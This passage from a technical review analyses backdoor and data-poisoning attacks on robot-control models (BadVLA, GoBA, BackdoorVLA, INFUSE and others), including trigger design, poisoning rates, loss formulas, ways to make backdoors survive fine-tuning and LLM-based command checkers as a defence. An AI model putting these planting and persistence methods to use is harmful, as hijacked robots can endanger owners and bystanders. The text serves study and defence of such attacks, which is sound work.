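The real car is a less demanding test than the robot arm in TrojanRobot because the car's software follows each command exactly, whereas the vision model's mistakes probably stopped many attacks on the arm. The physical trials confirm that a poisoned adapter can move a real car, but they would probably have given similar results on any working car with the same software.

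The small set of commands also makes the attack easier. The robot can already turn left, so the model only has to output the wrong one of four familiar commands, whereas BEAT's agent had to learn a new series of actions. The researchers suggest their system would work with other kinds of ROS 2 command, and it may, but they did not test whether a backdoor could direct a longer task.

Clean accuracy fell from nearly 100% to as low as 93%, which could reveal the attack. At 93%, the robot would get about one ordinary request in 14 wrong, and an owner might well notice that in a robot with only four movements. The paper gives no result for an adapter trained only on clean examples, so the poisoned examples may not have caused the whole drop.

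It's also unclear why a builder would want this adapter. If the base models could already follow nearly every instruction without it, installing it would only make the robot worse. Victims in BALD had a better reason to download a poisoned model, since general LLMs did poorly on BALD's tasks without fine-tuning. A realistic attacker would have to offer an adapter that improves the robot.

### The trigger phrase and the poisoned examples

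The trigger was the phrase "robot car". The robot obeyed "Move the car forward", but adding the word "robot" before "car" usually made it turn left.

The owner of a robot car could easily say this phrase unprompted, which suits a threat model where the attacker cannot access the robot in use. The phrase also looks normal, so a filter that removes strange words would probably not remove it. But an owner who says it often will soon notice that the robot keeps turning left, and may find the cause by rewording the request.

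The researchers don't report testing similar phrases, such as "robotic car" or "robot vehicle", so the backdoor may activate too often, as some of BALD's backdoors did. High accuracy on ordinary requests doesn't rule this out, because those requests may not resemble the trigger. When Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching models with a similar trigger, the models rarely reacted to it.

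Each adapter was trained on about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 37.5%, compared with 4% in *AttackVLA*. This is not a small proportion, although Xie and Wei-Kocsis write that their ratio is consistent with earlier findings that a small proportion of poisoned data can plant a backdoor.

The high rate is realistic for an attacker who trains their own adapter, but not for someone who contributes a few examples to a large shared dataset. If the results of Souly and colleagues apply to robot commands, 300 poisoned examples might also work when mixed with many more clean ones. The ROS 2 experiment used only one mixture, so it can't show whether they would.

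### Checking commands with a second LLM

To defend the robot, Xie and Wei-Kocsis placed a second LLM between the first one and the control program. This checker, Llama-3-8B, received the user's original request and the proposed JSON command. If the two matched, the command went to the wheels. Otherwise, the system blocked it and displayed a warning.

The check reduced attack success from about 83% to about 20%. It needs no information about the trigger and doesn't have to inspect the adapter. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, so the check appears to have blocked few legitimate commands. An owner who noticed that the warnings all followed the same phrase would also have a good reason to replace the adapter.

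Still, about a quarter of the malicious commands got past the checker. That is a poor result for such an easy comparison. For example, the request might be to go forward and the command to turn left. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes.

The delay is also surprisingly long. The first LLM needed less than a second to produce a command, so one might expect a second model of similar size to add about another second. The researchers attribute the rise to running two models and comparing meanings, but do not report how long each step took. If the checker wrote a long explanation before each verdict, or if the computer had to keep switching between the two models, a better setup could be much faster. The figure of 8 to 9 seconds therefore applies to this particular checker, and other designs may take less time.

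The effect of the delay depends on the robot. In the researchers' examples, the car moves for one second and then waits for its next command, so a slow check mainly makes the car tedious to use. A robot that kept moving at one metre per second until it received a new command would travel eight or nine metres before it responded. The owner could exempt emergency stops from the check, because stopping is usually safe even if the command is wrong.

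The system has only four movements, so it may not need a second LLM. A few lines of ordinary code could look for "forward", "backward", "left" or "right" in the request and compare that word with the speeds in the command. This would take almost no time and catch most of the attacks in the experiment. An LLM becomes useful when people phrase their requests more freely, as in "come over here" or "go round the table".

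Open-ended requests are also harder to check. Many different commands would be reasonable responses to "tidy the room", so a harmful one might not contradict the request. The checker would need to know what is in the room and what the robot has already done. It would also have to run independently of the suspect adapter, as it did in this experiment, because it reads the same request and the trigger could otherwise affect it too.

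Even a perfect checker can only block a malicious command. The robot then stays where it is, so an attacker who only wanted the task to fail has succeeded. To recover, the system could ask the unmodified base model for a new command, which would work if that model can do the task without the adapter.

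## Backdoors learned from robot demonstrations: from BadVLA to one per cent poisoning

The model in the ROS 2 experiment only had to choose the wrong command out of four. A VLA controls an arm through a long series of small movements, each based on a recent camera image, and a simulated tabletop task can take several hundred of them. An attacker can make the robot fail by disrupting only a few of these movements, but has to control nearly all of them to make it do a different job.

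### Why spoiling a task is easier than redirecting it

A VLA learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. To poison its training data, an attacker adds recordings in which the trigger is in view and the arm does something other than the instructed task. For example, the trigger might be a box, and the instruction might be to put a can of soup in a basket, but the person steering the arm picks up the box instead. After training on these and many normal recordings, the model should reach for the box when it is in view and for the soup otherwise.

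The difficulty starts once the arm moves, because the robot's camera soon captures images that don't quite match those in the few poisoned recordings. A small error may then restore normal behaviour or leave the arm with no good next movement.

In *Sparse Poison*, Huang and colleagues divided a redirected task into five stages: the gripper comes within 8 cm of the object, both fingers touch it, the object rises at least 5 cm, the gripper lets go, and the object rests on its plate for 12 consecutive time steps. If an arm passed each stage 90% of the time, it would complete the whole task about 59% of the time ($0.9^5\approx0.59$).

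*TMT* (2026), a study of how to detect such backdoors, shows three of them on one simulated task, putting a can of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. With BadVLA, the trigger makes the arm wander away from the objects. With DropVLA, the arm approaches an object normally, but then the gripper opens and the task fails. With GoBA, the arm picks up and carries away a box labelled as toxic instead of the food.

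### BadVLA: making the trigger look unfamiliar

*BadVLA* assumes that the victim pays the attacker to train the model, so the attacker has the weights and can change the training procedure, including the loss. The attack divides the VLA into a perception part, which turns the camera image into numerical features, and the rest of the model, which turns those features and the instruction into movements.

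In the first stage of training, the attacker changes only the perception part. Let $p(x)$ be its features for an input $x$, $p_0(x)$ the features from a frozen copy of the original, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ the same input with the trigger added. The attacker minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p(x_i)-p_0(x_i)\rVert^2-\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p(\mathcal{A}(x_i))-p(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps the features of ordinary images where they were, while the second pushes the features of triggered images far away from them. This training reduced the cosine similarity between an image's features with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

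In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only, so the rest never learns what to do with the features that the trigger produces. When the trigger appears, the arm starts off normally, drifts from its path and eventually misses its grasp. The attacker can't choose what the robot does, because nobody has taught it a harmful movement.

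BadVLA tested OpenVLA on four sets of LIBERO tasks with three triggers: a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick. With the trigger present, the robot completed no tasks in ten of the twelve combinations and 5% of tasks in the other two. Without it, the robot completed 93% to 100% of tasks, about the same as a clean model.

They scored the attack with a formula that allows for ordinary failures. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the backdoored robot's success rates with and without the trigger, and $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_0$ those of a clean robot. Then

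$$\text{ASR}=\min\left\{1,\left(1-\frac{s_1}{\hat s_1}\right)\frac{s_0}{\hat s_0}\right\}.$$

An attack scores well only if the trigger makes the robot fail tasks that a clean robot would have completed, and the backdoored robot still works without the trigger. For the pixel block on LIBERO-10, $s_1$ was zero and clean success fell from 96.7% to 95.0%, which gives a score of 98.2%. Average scores for the three triggers ranged from 96% to 98%. The researchers also report that the backdoor survives fine-tuning on new tasks.

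BadVLA compared its method with plain data poisoning, which added the trigger to images and labelled them with random movements. The robot trained this way completed none of its tasks, with or without the trigger, and the paper concluded that the usual poisoning methods fail on VLAs. That conclusion is too broad, because a robot that fails every task even without the trigger has been badly trained, and other researchers soon planted backdoors with poisoned recordings alone. Random movements probably gave the model nothing consistent to imitate, whereas a recording of a person moving a box gives it a consistent action to copy.

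### GoBA: an object that becomes the new goal

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can add recordings to a public dataset but has no control over training and doesn't know which model the victim will use. The attack, GoBA, uses a box with a toxic warning label as its trigger. In the poisoned recordings, a person steers the simulated arm to pick up the box and set it down on the right of the table, but each recording keeps its original instruction. Zhou and colleagues show the arm moving the box this way even when told to open a drawer.

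The poisoning rate was 10%. Each LIBERO set has 500 clean recordings, so this works out at about 55 poisoned ones per set.

They sorted the trials with the box in view into three levels, to distinguish a redirected robot from one that merely fails. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO sets.

| Level | What the robot does | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing to do" | It touches no object | 0% | 3% |
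| "Try to do" | It touches or lifts the box but doesn't finish the attacker's task | 3% | 37% |
| "Success to do" | It puts the box where the attacker wanted | 97% | 58% |

The abstract reports 97% but omits that this figure is for π0 alone. On OpenVLA, the attack redirected the whole task in little more than half of the trials. Counting only failures would have hidden this difference, because both robots failed at their proper task in about 99% of trials or more.

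Zhou and colleagues link the gap to how the two models produce movements. OpenVLA outputs them as tokens one after another, while π0 uses flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a sequence of movements. They tested only one model of each kind, so they can't separate this from other differences between the models. A simpler explanation is that π0 controls robots better. It completed 85% to 99% of its ordinary tasks before the attack, compared with 54% to 88% for OpenVLA, and a model that is better at picking up objects will also be better at picking up the wrong one. In the TrojanRobot experiments, too, the attack worked better on arms with better vision models.

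They then varied the trigger on OpenVLA, using a packet of cookies instead of the toxic box. Plain white packaging raised success from 62% to 77%. With a knife, the arm finished the task in only 26% of trials and touched the knife without finishing in 59%, because a knife is hard to grasp. The researchers illustrate the danger with a kitchen robot that picks up a knife and injures someone, but this result suggests that such an attack would be less reliable than one that moves a box, at least with a similar gripper and model.

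The size of the packet made little difference as long as it was the same in training and testing. A packet with a thousandth of the normal volume worked in 52% of trials and a normal one in 49%. But a model trained on one size mostly did not respond to the others, so a bystander would be unlikely to set off the backdoor with just any packet. An extra packet placed far from the original lowered success by 7 percentage points, and another placed close to it brought the loss to as much as 35.

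The size test also shows how loosely the researchers used "success". One attack goal was to make the arm pick up the correct object and put it in the wrong place. The researchers called the attack unsuccessful when it scored 49% in a comparison with other goals, but successful when it scored 52% on the same goal in the size test.

GoBA is better evidence of a threat to someone who fine-tunes a model on a small dataset from a stranger than of a threat to massive datasets. Li and colleagues' survey of VLA safety treats it as a sign that sparse, mislabelled recordings in a massive dataset can hijack a robot, but a poisoning rate of 10% is not sparse, and 55 recordings would be a tiny share of the 970,000 that OpenVLA learned from.

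### A dropped object, a slow drift or a borrowed task

Several other attacks fall between making the robot fail and fully redirecting it. TabVLA, by Xu, Zheng and colleagues, makes the gripper open when the trigger appears, as does DropVLA, which has the same lead researcher. SilentDrift gradually pushes the arm off its path by exploiting the sequences of movements that many VLAs carry out between camera images.

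TabVLA, which Xu and colleagues call a targeted attack, is targeted in the sense that the attacker chose the movement. That movement is a single action, opening the gripper, and the attacker doesn't control where the object lands. BackdoorVLA, which Li and colleagues introduced in *AttackVLA*, is targeted in a stronger sense. When an extra object is on the table and an odd word is in the instruction, the arm should carry out a complete sequence of actions from a different task.

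They made the poisoned data by taking normal recordings, adding the object and the word, and replacing the movements with those of the other task. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the attack succeeded in an average of 75% of trials on OpenVLA, 52% on SpatialVLA and 48% on π0-fast, a faster-training version of π0. Success rates varied widely between tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene stays the same and only the instruction changes, the attack succeeded in 92% of trials on OpenVLA but 10% on π0-fast.

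The varied tasks of LIBERO-10 were the hardest to redirect, with 28% attack success across the three models. Li and colleagues think the poisoned recordings were too few to cover such different situations. The results on OpenVLA support this, since attack success on LIBERO-10 rose from 8% at a poisoning rate of 2% to 49% at a rate of 10%. But a higher rate did not always raise success. On the simpler LIBERO-Object tasks, it fell from 100% at a rate of 4% to 85% at a rate of 10%.

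| Attack | What the trigger makes the robot do | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Drift off and fail | The training |
| TabVLA | Open the gripper | Some of the recordings |
| SilentDrift | Leave its path gradually | Some of the recordings |
| GoBA | Move the trigger object to a chosen place | Some of the recordings |
| BackdoorVLA | Carry out a different task | Some of the recordings, and a word in the instruction |

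### Five recordings in 500

GoBA used a poisoning rate of 10%, and BackdoorVLA used 4%. Huang and colleagues later retested both at 1%, or five recordings in a set of 500, and compared them with a new method. In two of the four LIBERO sets, the attacker wanted the arm to pick up a cup and put it on a plate, whatever the instruction. In the other two, the arm had to put an object in a basket or move a bottle of tomato sauce to a certain part of the tabletop. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task, averaged over all four sets, with 500 triggered trials for each model and set.

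| Model | GoBA | BackdoorVLA | New method | Clean success: clean model / new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8% | 11% | 75% | 77% / 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17% | 17% | 79% | 97% / 93% |
| π0 | 13% | 18% | 78% | 94% / 91% |
| π0.5 | 14% | 17% | 80% | 97% / 93% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts several movements at once.

In the older attacks, five recordings were enough to teach the robot to reach for the trigger object but not how to finish the task. In a closer look at OpenVLA-OFT on one of the sets with the cup, the arm nearly always approached the cup. With GoBA, the share of trials still on course fell by 50 percentage points between lifting the cup and letting go. With BackdoorVLA, it fell by 45 points between letting go and a stable placement.

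On the LIBERO-Goal tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA made the robot fail the owner's task in 94% of trials and reach the attacker's goal in 36%.

### Changing the object and separating the updates

The new method adjusts the trigger object before changing the model. Huang and colleagues used a simulation to calculate how small changes in the object's surface pattern, size or position would affect the model's output. They adjusted the object until the model's attention shifted towards it and away from the object named in the instruction, and the predicted movements came closer to those the attacker wanted. The model then has less to learn from the few poisoned recordings, because it already responds strongly to the trigger.

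They next dealt with the clean recordings, which interfere with learning from the poisoned ones. Let $g_c$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the loss on clean and poisoned recordings. Each gradient points in the direction that increases its loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an ordinary training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on the poisoned recordings by approximately

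$$-\eta\left(0.99\,g_c\cdot g_t+0.01\,\lVert g_t\rVert^2\right).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, both terms lower the loss and the robot learns the backdoor. If they conflict, $g_c\cdot g_t$ is negative, and training on the clean recordings, which have 99 times the weight, undoes some of the progress made on the poisoned ones. For gradients of equal length, a cosine just below −0.01 would cancel that progress. Huang and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.10 in ordinary training. The robot can still learn the backdoor, probably because the model fits the poisoned recordings badly at first, so their gradients are longer.

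To reduce the conflict between clean and poisoned training, the method trains two adapters, one on clean recordings and the other on poisoned ones, so neither set can overwrite the weights learned from the other. Both adapters affect every movement, however, so the poisoned one could still disrupt normal work. The method therefore corrects the poisoned adapter's updates when they would increase the loss on clean data. The share of training steps with conflicting gradients fell from 68% to 38%. After training, the attacker merges both adapters into the model, leaving no separate file that a suspicious owner could remove.

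Adjusting the cup mattered more than using separate adapters. On OpenVLA-OFT and one LIBERO set, the complete method reached the attacker's goal in 86% of trials. That rate fell to 20% with the original cup and to 69% with the adjusted cup and a single shared adapter.

The comparison with GoBA and BackdoorVLA was not entirely fair. On OpenVLA-OFT, the new method started from a model that had already learned the LIBERO tasks, while the older attacks started from the base model. This probably explains little of the difference in attack success, because the version with the original cup also started from the trained model and reached only 20%, but it may explain much of the difference in normal performance. With GoBA, OpenVLA-OFT completed only 58% of the long LIBERO tasks, compared with about 95% for a clean model. Five bad recordings in 500 are unlikely to cause such a large drop, and in the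 original GoBA tests a poisoning rate of 10% caused almost no drop.

### What "1% poisoning" requires

One per cent of the data is only five recordings, but the attacker must do far more than slip them into someone else's dataset. The attacker must have the model's weights to adjust the cup, know which recordings are poisoned to send them to the right adapter, and run the training. This is closer to BadVLA's threat model than to GoBA's. Someone who could only upload five recordings would be limited to the older attacks, which reached the attacker's goal in 8% to 18% of trials on average.

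An attacker who runs the training also has less reason to keep the poisoning rate low, because the victim receives a finished model and may never see the data. As in BALD, the attacker can use as many poisoned examples as they like, as long as the robot still works. A low rate still saves the effort of recording demonstrations and may protect normal performance.

The 69% result for a single shared adapter is more worrying because it raises the possibility that someone could adjust an object using a public copy of a model and then contribute only recordings. Huang and colleagues did not test this. The victim's model might differ from the public copy, and the single-adapter version they tested may still have used the extra attention targets, which a victim's normal training would not include. If the attack worked under those conditions, five recordings would seriously threaten anyone who fine-tunes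 on shared data.

### Trials on real arms

BadVLA and GoBA were simulation studies, but two of the other teams also used real arms. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 to control a six-jointed PiPER arm on four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl. Each task had 200 clean recordings and two poisoned ones. The attacker wanted the arm to put a blue cup on a white plate whenever the cup was on the table.

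The arm did so in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed at its proper task in 72 (90%). Without the cup, it still failed at 40% of its tasks, compared with 37.5% for a model trained on clean data alone. On the hardest task, which had two steps, the arm completed the attacker's job in 70% of trials and its own in 30%, because the attacker's job was easier.

Li and colleagues tested BackdoorVLA on a seven-jointed Franka arm with π0-fast, at a poisoning rate of 4%. The robot's proper task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube was on the table and the instruction contained the odd word, the arm was meant to put some fried chicken either in the rubbish or on the plate. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials, and without the trigger the arm completed its proper task 60% of the time. These rates are close to those on the PiPER arm, but the rates don't show which method is better because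 the arms, models and tasks all differed.

TabVLA lost much more of its effect outside the simulator. Its success rate on π0-fast was 93% to 95% in simulation and 20% on the real arm. Li and colleagues' scoring may partly explain the drop. They report how often the arm stayed static throughout, although TabVLA is meant to open the gripper. In the real trial they illustrate, the arm moves and then drops the chicken.

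### Reproductions on a smaller model

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) obtained much lower results for some of these attacks in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*. They reproduced BadVLA, TabVLA and SilentDrift as comparisons for their own backdoors, which a word in the instruction can turn off. They used SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, about a fifteenth as many as OpenVLA, and recordings of two tasks, sorting cubes and moving a toy brick. BadVLA scored 38% on the cubes and 82% on the brick, while SilentDrift scored 0% on both.

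Four groups have now tested BadVLA, and they counted different things:

| Study | Models | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | OpenVLA | The task fails, with an allowance for ordinary failures | 96–98% |
| Li and colleagues, *AttackVLA* | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA, π0-fast | The task fails | 98–100% |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5 | The task fails | 67–91% |
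| Syeda and Elmahallawy | SmolVLA | The first predicted movement resembles a chosen "fail" movement | 38% and 82% |

Syeda and Elmahallawy got these scores without running a robot. They added the trigger to 100 images from recordings the model had not trained on, then checked whether the first of its 50 predicted movements was close to the fail movement. This test suits an attack that teaches one particular movement, but not BadVLA as originally designed, which teaches none. BadVLA leaves the arm to move incoherently, and that can ruin the task without the arm ever making the fail movement.

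Another of their measurements suggests that this is what happened. They trained a detector to recognise unusual movements, set so that it would wrongly flag about 10% of normal ones. When the trigger was present, it flagged 98% of BadVLA's movements on the cubes and 99% on the brick. The trigger therefore changed the robot's behaviour almost every time on both tasks, and 38% probably understates how often the cube task would have failed.

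The training may have differed too. Syeda and Elmahallawy give BadVLA a poisoning rate of 20%, but the original method has no such rate in the usual sense, because it trains in two stages, first the perception part on triggered images and then the rest on clean data. They kept each attack's trigger and target but don't state whether they kept BadVLA's two stages. If they used ordinary poisoning instead, they tested a different attack with the same trigger.

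SilentDrift's zero is harder to interpret because the attack moves the arm off course gradually, so a test of the first movement could miss it even if it worked. The detector flagged no more of its movements than it would flag by mistake, which suggests that the backdoor had little effect. But the overall distribution of movements shifted substantially on both tasks when the trigger was present. Syeda and Elmahallawy conclude that the model did not learn the backdoor at the 2% poisoning rate they copied from the original study. They may be right, but a test that follows the arm through a whole task would be more convincing.

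They draw the same conclusion about TabVLA, although it scored 38% on the cubes and 73% on the brick. Those scores do exaggerate its effect, because 14% of the movements on the cubes and 44% on the brick resembled the fail movement even without the trigger. The trigger therefore added only 24 and 29 percentage points. An open gripper is a normal part of picking things up, which may be why there were so many false matches.

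The smaller model could also have made the backdoors harder to learn, but Syeda and Elmahallawy did not test this by reproducing the older attacks on a large model. The data clearly matter, since BadVLA's score more than doubled from one task to the other with the same model and poisoning rate. The number of poisoned recordings may also matter. A rate of 2% could mean very few recordings in a small dataset, and Souly and colleagues found in work on text that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

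Running the reproduced models on a physical arm and counting failed tasks would settle much of this. Syeda and Elmahallawy show a real arm misbehaving, but they scripted its movements by hand and left trials of a trained, poisoned model for later.

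## Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor? The INFUSE experiments

In most of the VLA experiments so far, the robot ran the poisoned model as the attacker had left it. Someone who downloads a base model will usually train it further on clean recordings of their own robot, and this might erase the backdoor. In earlier experiments, clean fine-tuning removed BEAT's backdoor completely, but BALD's phrase backdoor still worked in 58% of tests afterwards. The fine-tuning test on TrojanRobot used too little data to be informative.

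In February 2026, *Inject Once Survive Later* introduced INFUSE, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. The attacker alters a VLA base model before publishing it. After that, they can't see the user's recordings, influence the fine-tuning or change the model again.

### Why a backdoor may fade or last

Clean recordings don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't train the model to ignore it. But ordinary tasks may depend on the same weights as the backdoor, so training that improves the model at those tasks can overwrite the backdoor by accident.

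Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with a short formula. Let $\mathcal{L}_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably obeys the trigger. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean training step of size $\eta$ then changes the backdoor loss by approximately

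$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\approx-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c.$$

If the gradients conflict, the product $g_b\cdot g_c$ is negative and the backdoor fades. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though the trigger never appears. If the product is close to zero, the backdoor stays as it was. This happens, for example, when clean training barely changes the weights that the backdoor relies on, and INFUSE tries to create this condition.

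The formula is accurate only for one small step. The gradients change as training goes on, so it can't predict where a model will be after thousands of steps.

### Finding the parts that hardly change

INFUSE fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on several clean datasets and measured how much each part changed, to find where a backdoor would be likely to survive fine-tuning. In this version of OpenVLA, a separate network called the action head turns the language model's features into movements. Another small network, the proprio projector, feeds in the positions of the robot's joints.

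They used three measures. The simplest is the average change in a part's weights,

$$D_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p=1}^{N_i}\left|\theta^{\text{after}}_{i,p}-\theta^{\text{before}}_{i,p}\right|,$$

where part $i$ has $N_i$ weights. Another measure multiplies each change by an estimate of how strongly that weight affects the loss, because a large change in an unimportant weight may have no effect. The last compares the part's output before and after fine-tuning on the same inputs, because many tiny changes can add up to a different behaviour. The researchers put the three results on a common scale, averaged them, and selected the parts with the lowest scores.

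The vision encoder, the network that connects it to the language model, and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the proprio projector. This is plausible, since a bowl looks much the same in every task, while the movements differ. The stable parts include the whole language model, so to plant the backdoor, INFUSE trains most of OpenVLA and freezes only the small action head and proprio projector.

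The attacker then makes recordings in which a blue mug is on the table and the arm performs the attacker's movement. Training minimizes the usual weighted sum of clean and poisoned losses but updates only the stable parts. The researchers planted the backdoor using LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and then fine-tuned the poisoned model on other, clean data, as a user would.

### Results after clean fine-tuning

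The table gives averages over the tasks in each row. For comparison, BadVLA, which makes images containing the trigger look unfamiliar to the model, went through the same fine-tuning.

| Model and test | Tasks completed without the trigger: clean model / INFUSE | Tasks completed with the trigger: INFUSE | ASR: INFUSE | ASR: BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four LIBERO sets | 96% / 95% | 3% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
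| π0.5, four LIBERO sets | 97% / 91% | 8% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, four SimplerEnv tasks | 43% / 41% | 1% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT on a real Franka arm, three tasks | 29% / 28% | 5% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The backdoor survived fine-tuning on all three models. It was weakest on π0.5, where the robot still completed 21% of the LIBERO-Spatial tasks with the mug in view. That model's clean performance also fell by about six percentage points, which is more than the paper's word "stable" suggests.

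Maps of the model's attention offer some support for the explanation. After fine-tuning, INFUSE's models still focused strongly on the mug, while the comparison models no longer did. The arm's path moved part of the way back towards normal, so clean training weakened the effect, but not enough for the robot to complete the task.

### What 96.6% attack success means

INFUSE uses the relative ASR formula from *BadVLA*, which compares the attacked robot with a clean one. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA with the INFUSE backdoor completed 2.0% of its tasks with the trigger and 95.6% without it. A clean model completed 96.2% with the mug on the table and 96.9% without. The score is therefore

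$$\left(1-\frac{2.0}{96.2}\right)\times\frac{95.6}{96.9}=0.979\times0.987=96.6\%.$$

Dividing by 96.2% accounts for the chance that an extra mug gets in the way of any robot, backdoored or not. The factor of 0.987 is a small penalty for the drop in ordinary performance.

The formula does not record what the arm did instead. The poisoned recordings taught a particular movement, but a robot that performed that movement, froze or missed the bowl would get the same score. These figures therefore show that sabotage survived fine-tuning, but not whether the attacker could still choose the robot's action.

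The formula can also count a general loss of performance as attack success. In one of INFUSE's comparison runs, on LIBERO-Object, the robot completed 76.0% of tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did not reduce task success, but the attack still scored 15.3% because both rates were well below those of the clean model. Readers can detect this problem by checking the two task success rates as well as the score.

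### The real arm

The researchers tested a seven-jointed Franka arm on knocking an object over, covering one with a towel and putting one in a box. The score of 79.8% is close to the simulation results, but the arm completed far fewer tasks than in simulation even without an attack. A clean model completed only 29.3% of the tasks, and the INFUSE model completed 28.3% without the trigger.

| Task | INFUSE without the trigger | INFUSE with the trigger | ASR |
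|---|---|---|---|
| Knock over | 44% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Cover with a towel | 23% | 6% | 71.9% |
| Put in a box | 18% | 2% | 88.9% |

The highest score in the table, on the box task, comes from a fall of 16 percentage points in the robot's success rate. Averaged over the three tasks, the trigger raised the failure rate from 72% to 95%. This is still evidence that the backdoor works on a physical arm, since the fall in success is consistent across tasks. But both an owner and an attacker checking whether the attack had worked would have a hard time telling it from the robot's normal failures.

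The same caution applies to SpatialVLA in simulation. A clean model succeeded in only 17% to 29% of attempts at three of the four tasks, but in every attempt at the fourth, putting an aubergine in a basket. On that easy task, which gives the clearest result, the backdoored model's success rate fell from 96% to zero when the trigger appeared.

### Does it matter where the backdoor is?

The most informative experiment compared the same backdoor in three places in OpenVLA. All figures are averages over the four LIBERO sets, measured after clean fine-tuning.

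| Parts the attacker trained | Tasks completed without the trigger | Tasks completed with the trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable parts only | 95% | 3% | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 92% | 53% | 42.2% |
| Fast-changing parts only | 85% | 83% | 10.8% |

The backdoor in the fast-changing parts had almost disappeared. The trigger lowered the success rate by about two points, so most of the 10.8% reflects general damage to the robot's skill.

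The middle row is more surprising, because training the whole model also trains the stable parts. A likely explanation is that the action head learns some of the attack when it is free to change, since it is closest to the movements. The user's training then overwrites what the action head learned, and what remains in the vision and language parts is not enough for the attack to work. If the attacker freezes the action head, the stable parts have to learn the whole attack.

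These rates were measured after fine-tuning, so by themselves they don't show how strong each backdoor was beforehand. A backdoor confined to the action head might have been weak from the start, because that network receives features from a vision system that never learned to pick out the mug. Some of the gap between 10.8% and 95.3% could therefore reflect how well each backdoor was planted rather than how much of it fine-tuning erased.

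### Two opposite results for BadVLA

The 31.7% for BadVLA contradicts the original paper, which also tested fine-tuning and concluded that the backdoor survived. BadVLA planted a backdoor in an OpenVLA model trained on one LIBERO set, then retrained the model on each of the others. Attack success across the 12 combinations ranged from 71% to 100% and averaged 93%. Both papers calculate attack success with the same formula, so that can't explain the difference.

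Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor may depend on which parts of the model it changes. BadVLA plants its backdoor in the perception part and then freezes that part. If it also stayed frozen during the later fine-tuning, high persistence would be unsurprising. INFUSE objects that an attacker can't normally influence how the user trains the model, and it found that BadVLA's effect collapsed under ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

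INFUSE's explanation also has a problem, because stability alone can't account for BadVLA's poor result. On OpenVLA, BadVLA plants its backdoor in the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model, and INFUSE itself measured that network as stable. The kind of backdoor may also matter. INFUSE trains the model on complete recordings of what to do when the mug is present, but BadVLA doesn't teach the robot any particular movement, so a small correction might be enough to bring BadVLA's unfamiliar features back within the range that the rest of the model can handle.

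### Does it survive "arbitrary" fine-tuning?

*Inject Once Survive Later* describes INFUSE as effective after "arbitrary" fine-tuning by the user, but the experiments support a narrower claim. For OpenVLA and π0.5, the user's data came from four LIBERO sets, which share a simulator and a robot arm with the LIBERO-90 tasks used to plant the backdoor.

The researchers also chose the stable parts by measuring changes during fine-tuning on these four LIBERO sets and on real-world recordings. Under the threat model, the attacker has no access to the user's data, but the researchers effectively used that data to design the attack. A gap of 100 to 1,000 times is so wide that it would probably appear on other datasets too, but keeping one dataset aside for the final test would have been a fairer check.

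The SpatialVLA experiment is the best evidence that a backdoor can survive a change of robot and dataset. The backdoor remained after the user fine-tuned the model on Bridge, a large collection of recordings from a different robot arm.

The list of stable parts may also partly reflect the training method. Many users train a small action head in full but use an adapter for the large vision and language parts, which restricts how those parts can change. The main results don't cover training every weight, training for much longer or using reinforcement learning, any of which could change the vision and language parts far more. The division between parts also depends on the model's design. The original OpenVLA has no separate action head, since its language model outputs the movements itself.

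"Clean" data in these experiments also excludes the trigger. But a user who records a robot in a real kitchen may well film an ordinary object like a blue mug while the arm behaves correctly, and those recordings would teach the model to ignore the mug. Training that pairs the trigger with correct behavior eliminated BALD's phrase backdoor, and a user could accidentally remove a backdoor triggered by a common object in the same way.

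The researchers also tried resetting some parts of the model to remove suspicious changes. Resetting up to 20% of them lowered attack success only from 95.3% to 90.4%. Heavily compressing the camera images lowered it to 87.5%, and adding random noise lowered it to 91.5%.

### Does a chosen action survive?

The *Sparse Poison* attack from Huang and colleagues makes the arm move an object of the attacker's choice. The researchers measured its persistence by counting how often OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's whole task on LIBERO-Spatial, a measure INFUSE did not use.

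| Further training on clean data | Attacker's task completed, with the trigger | Proper task completed, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

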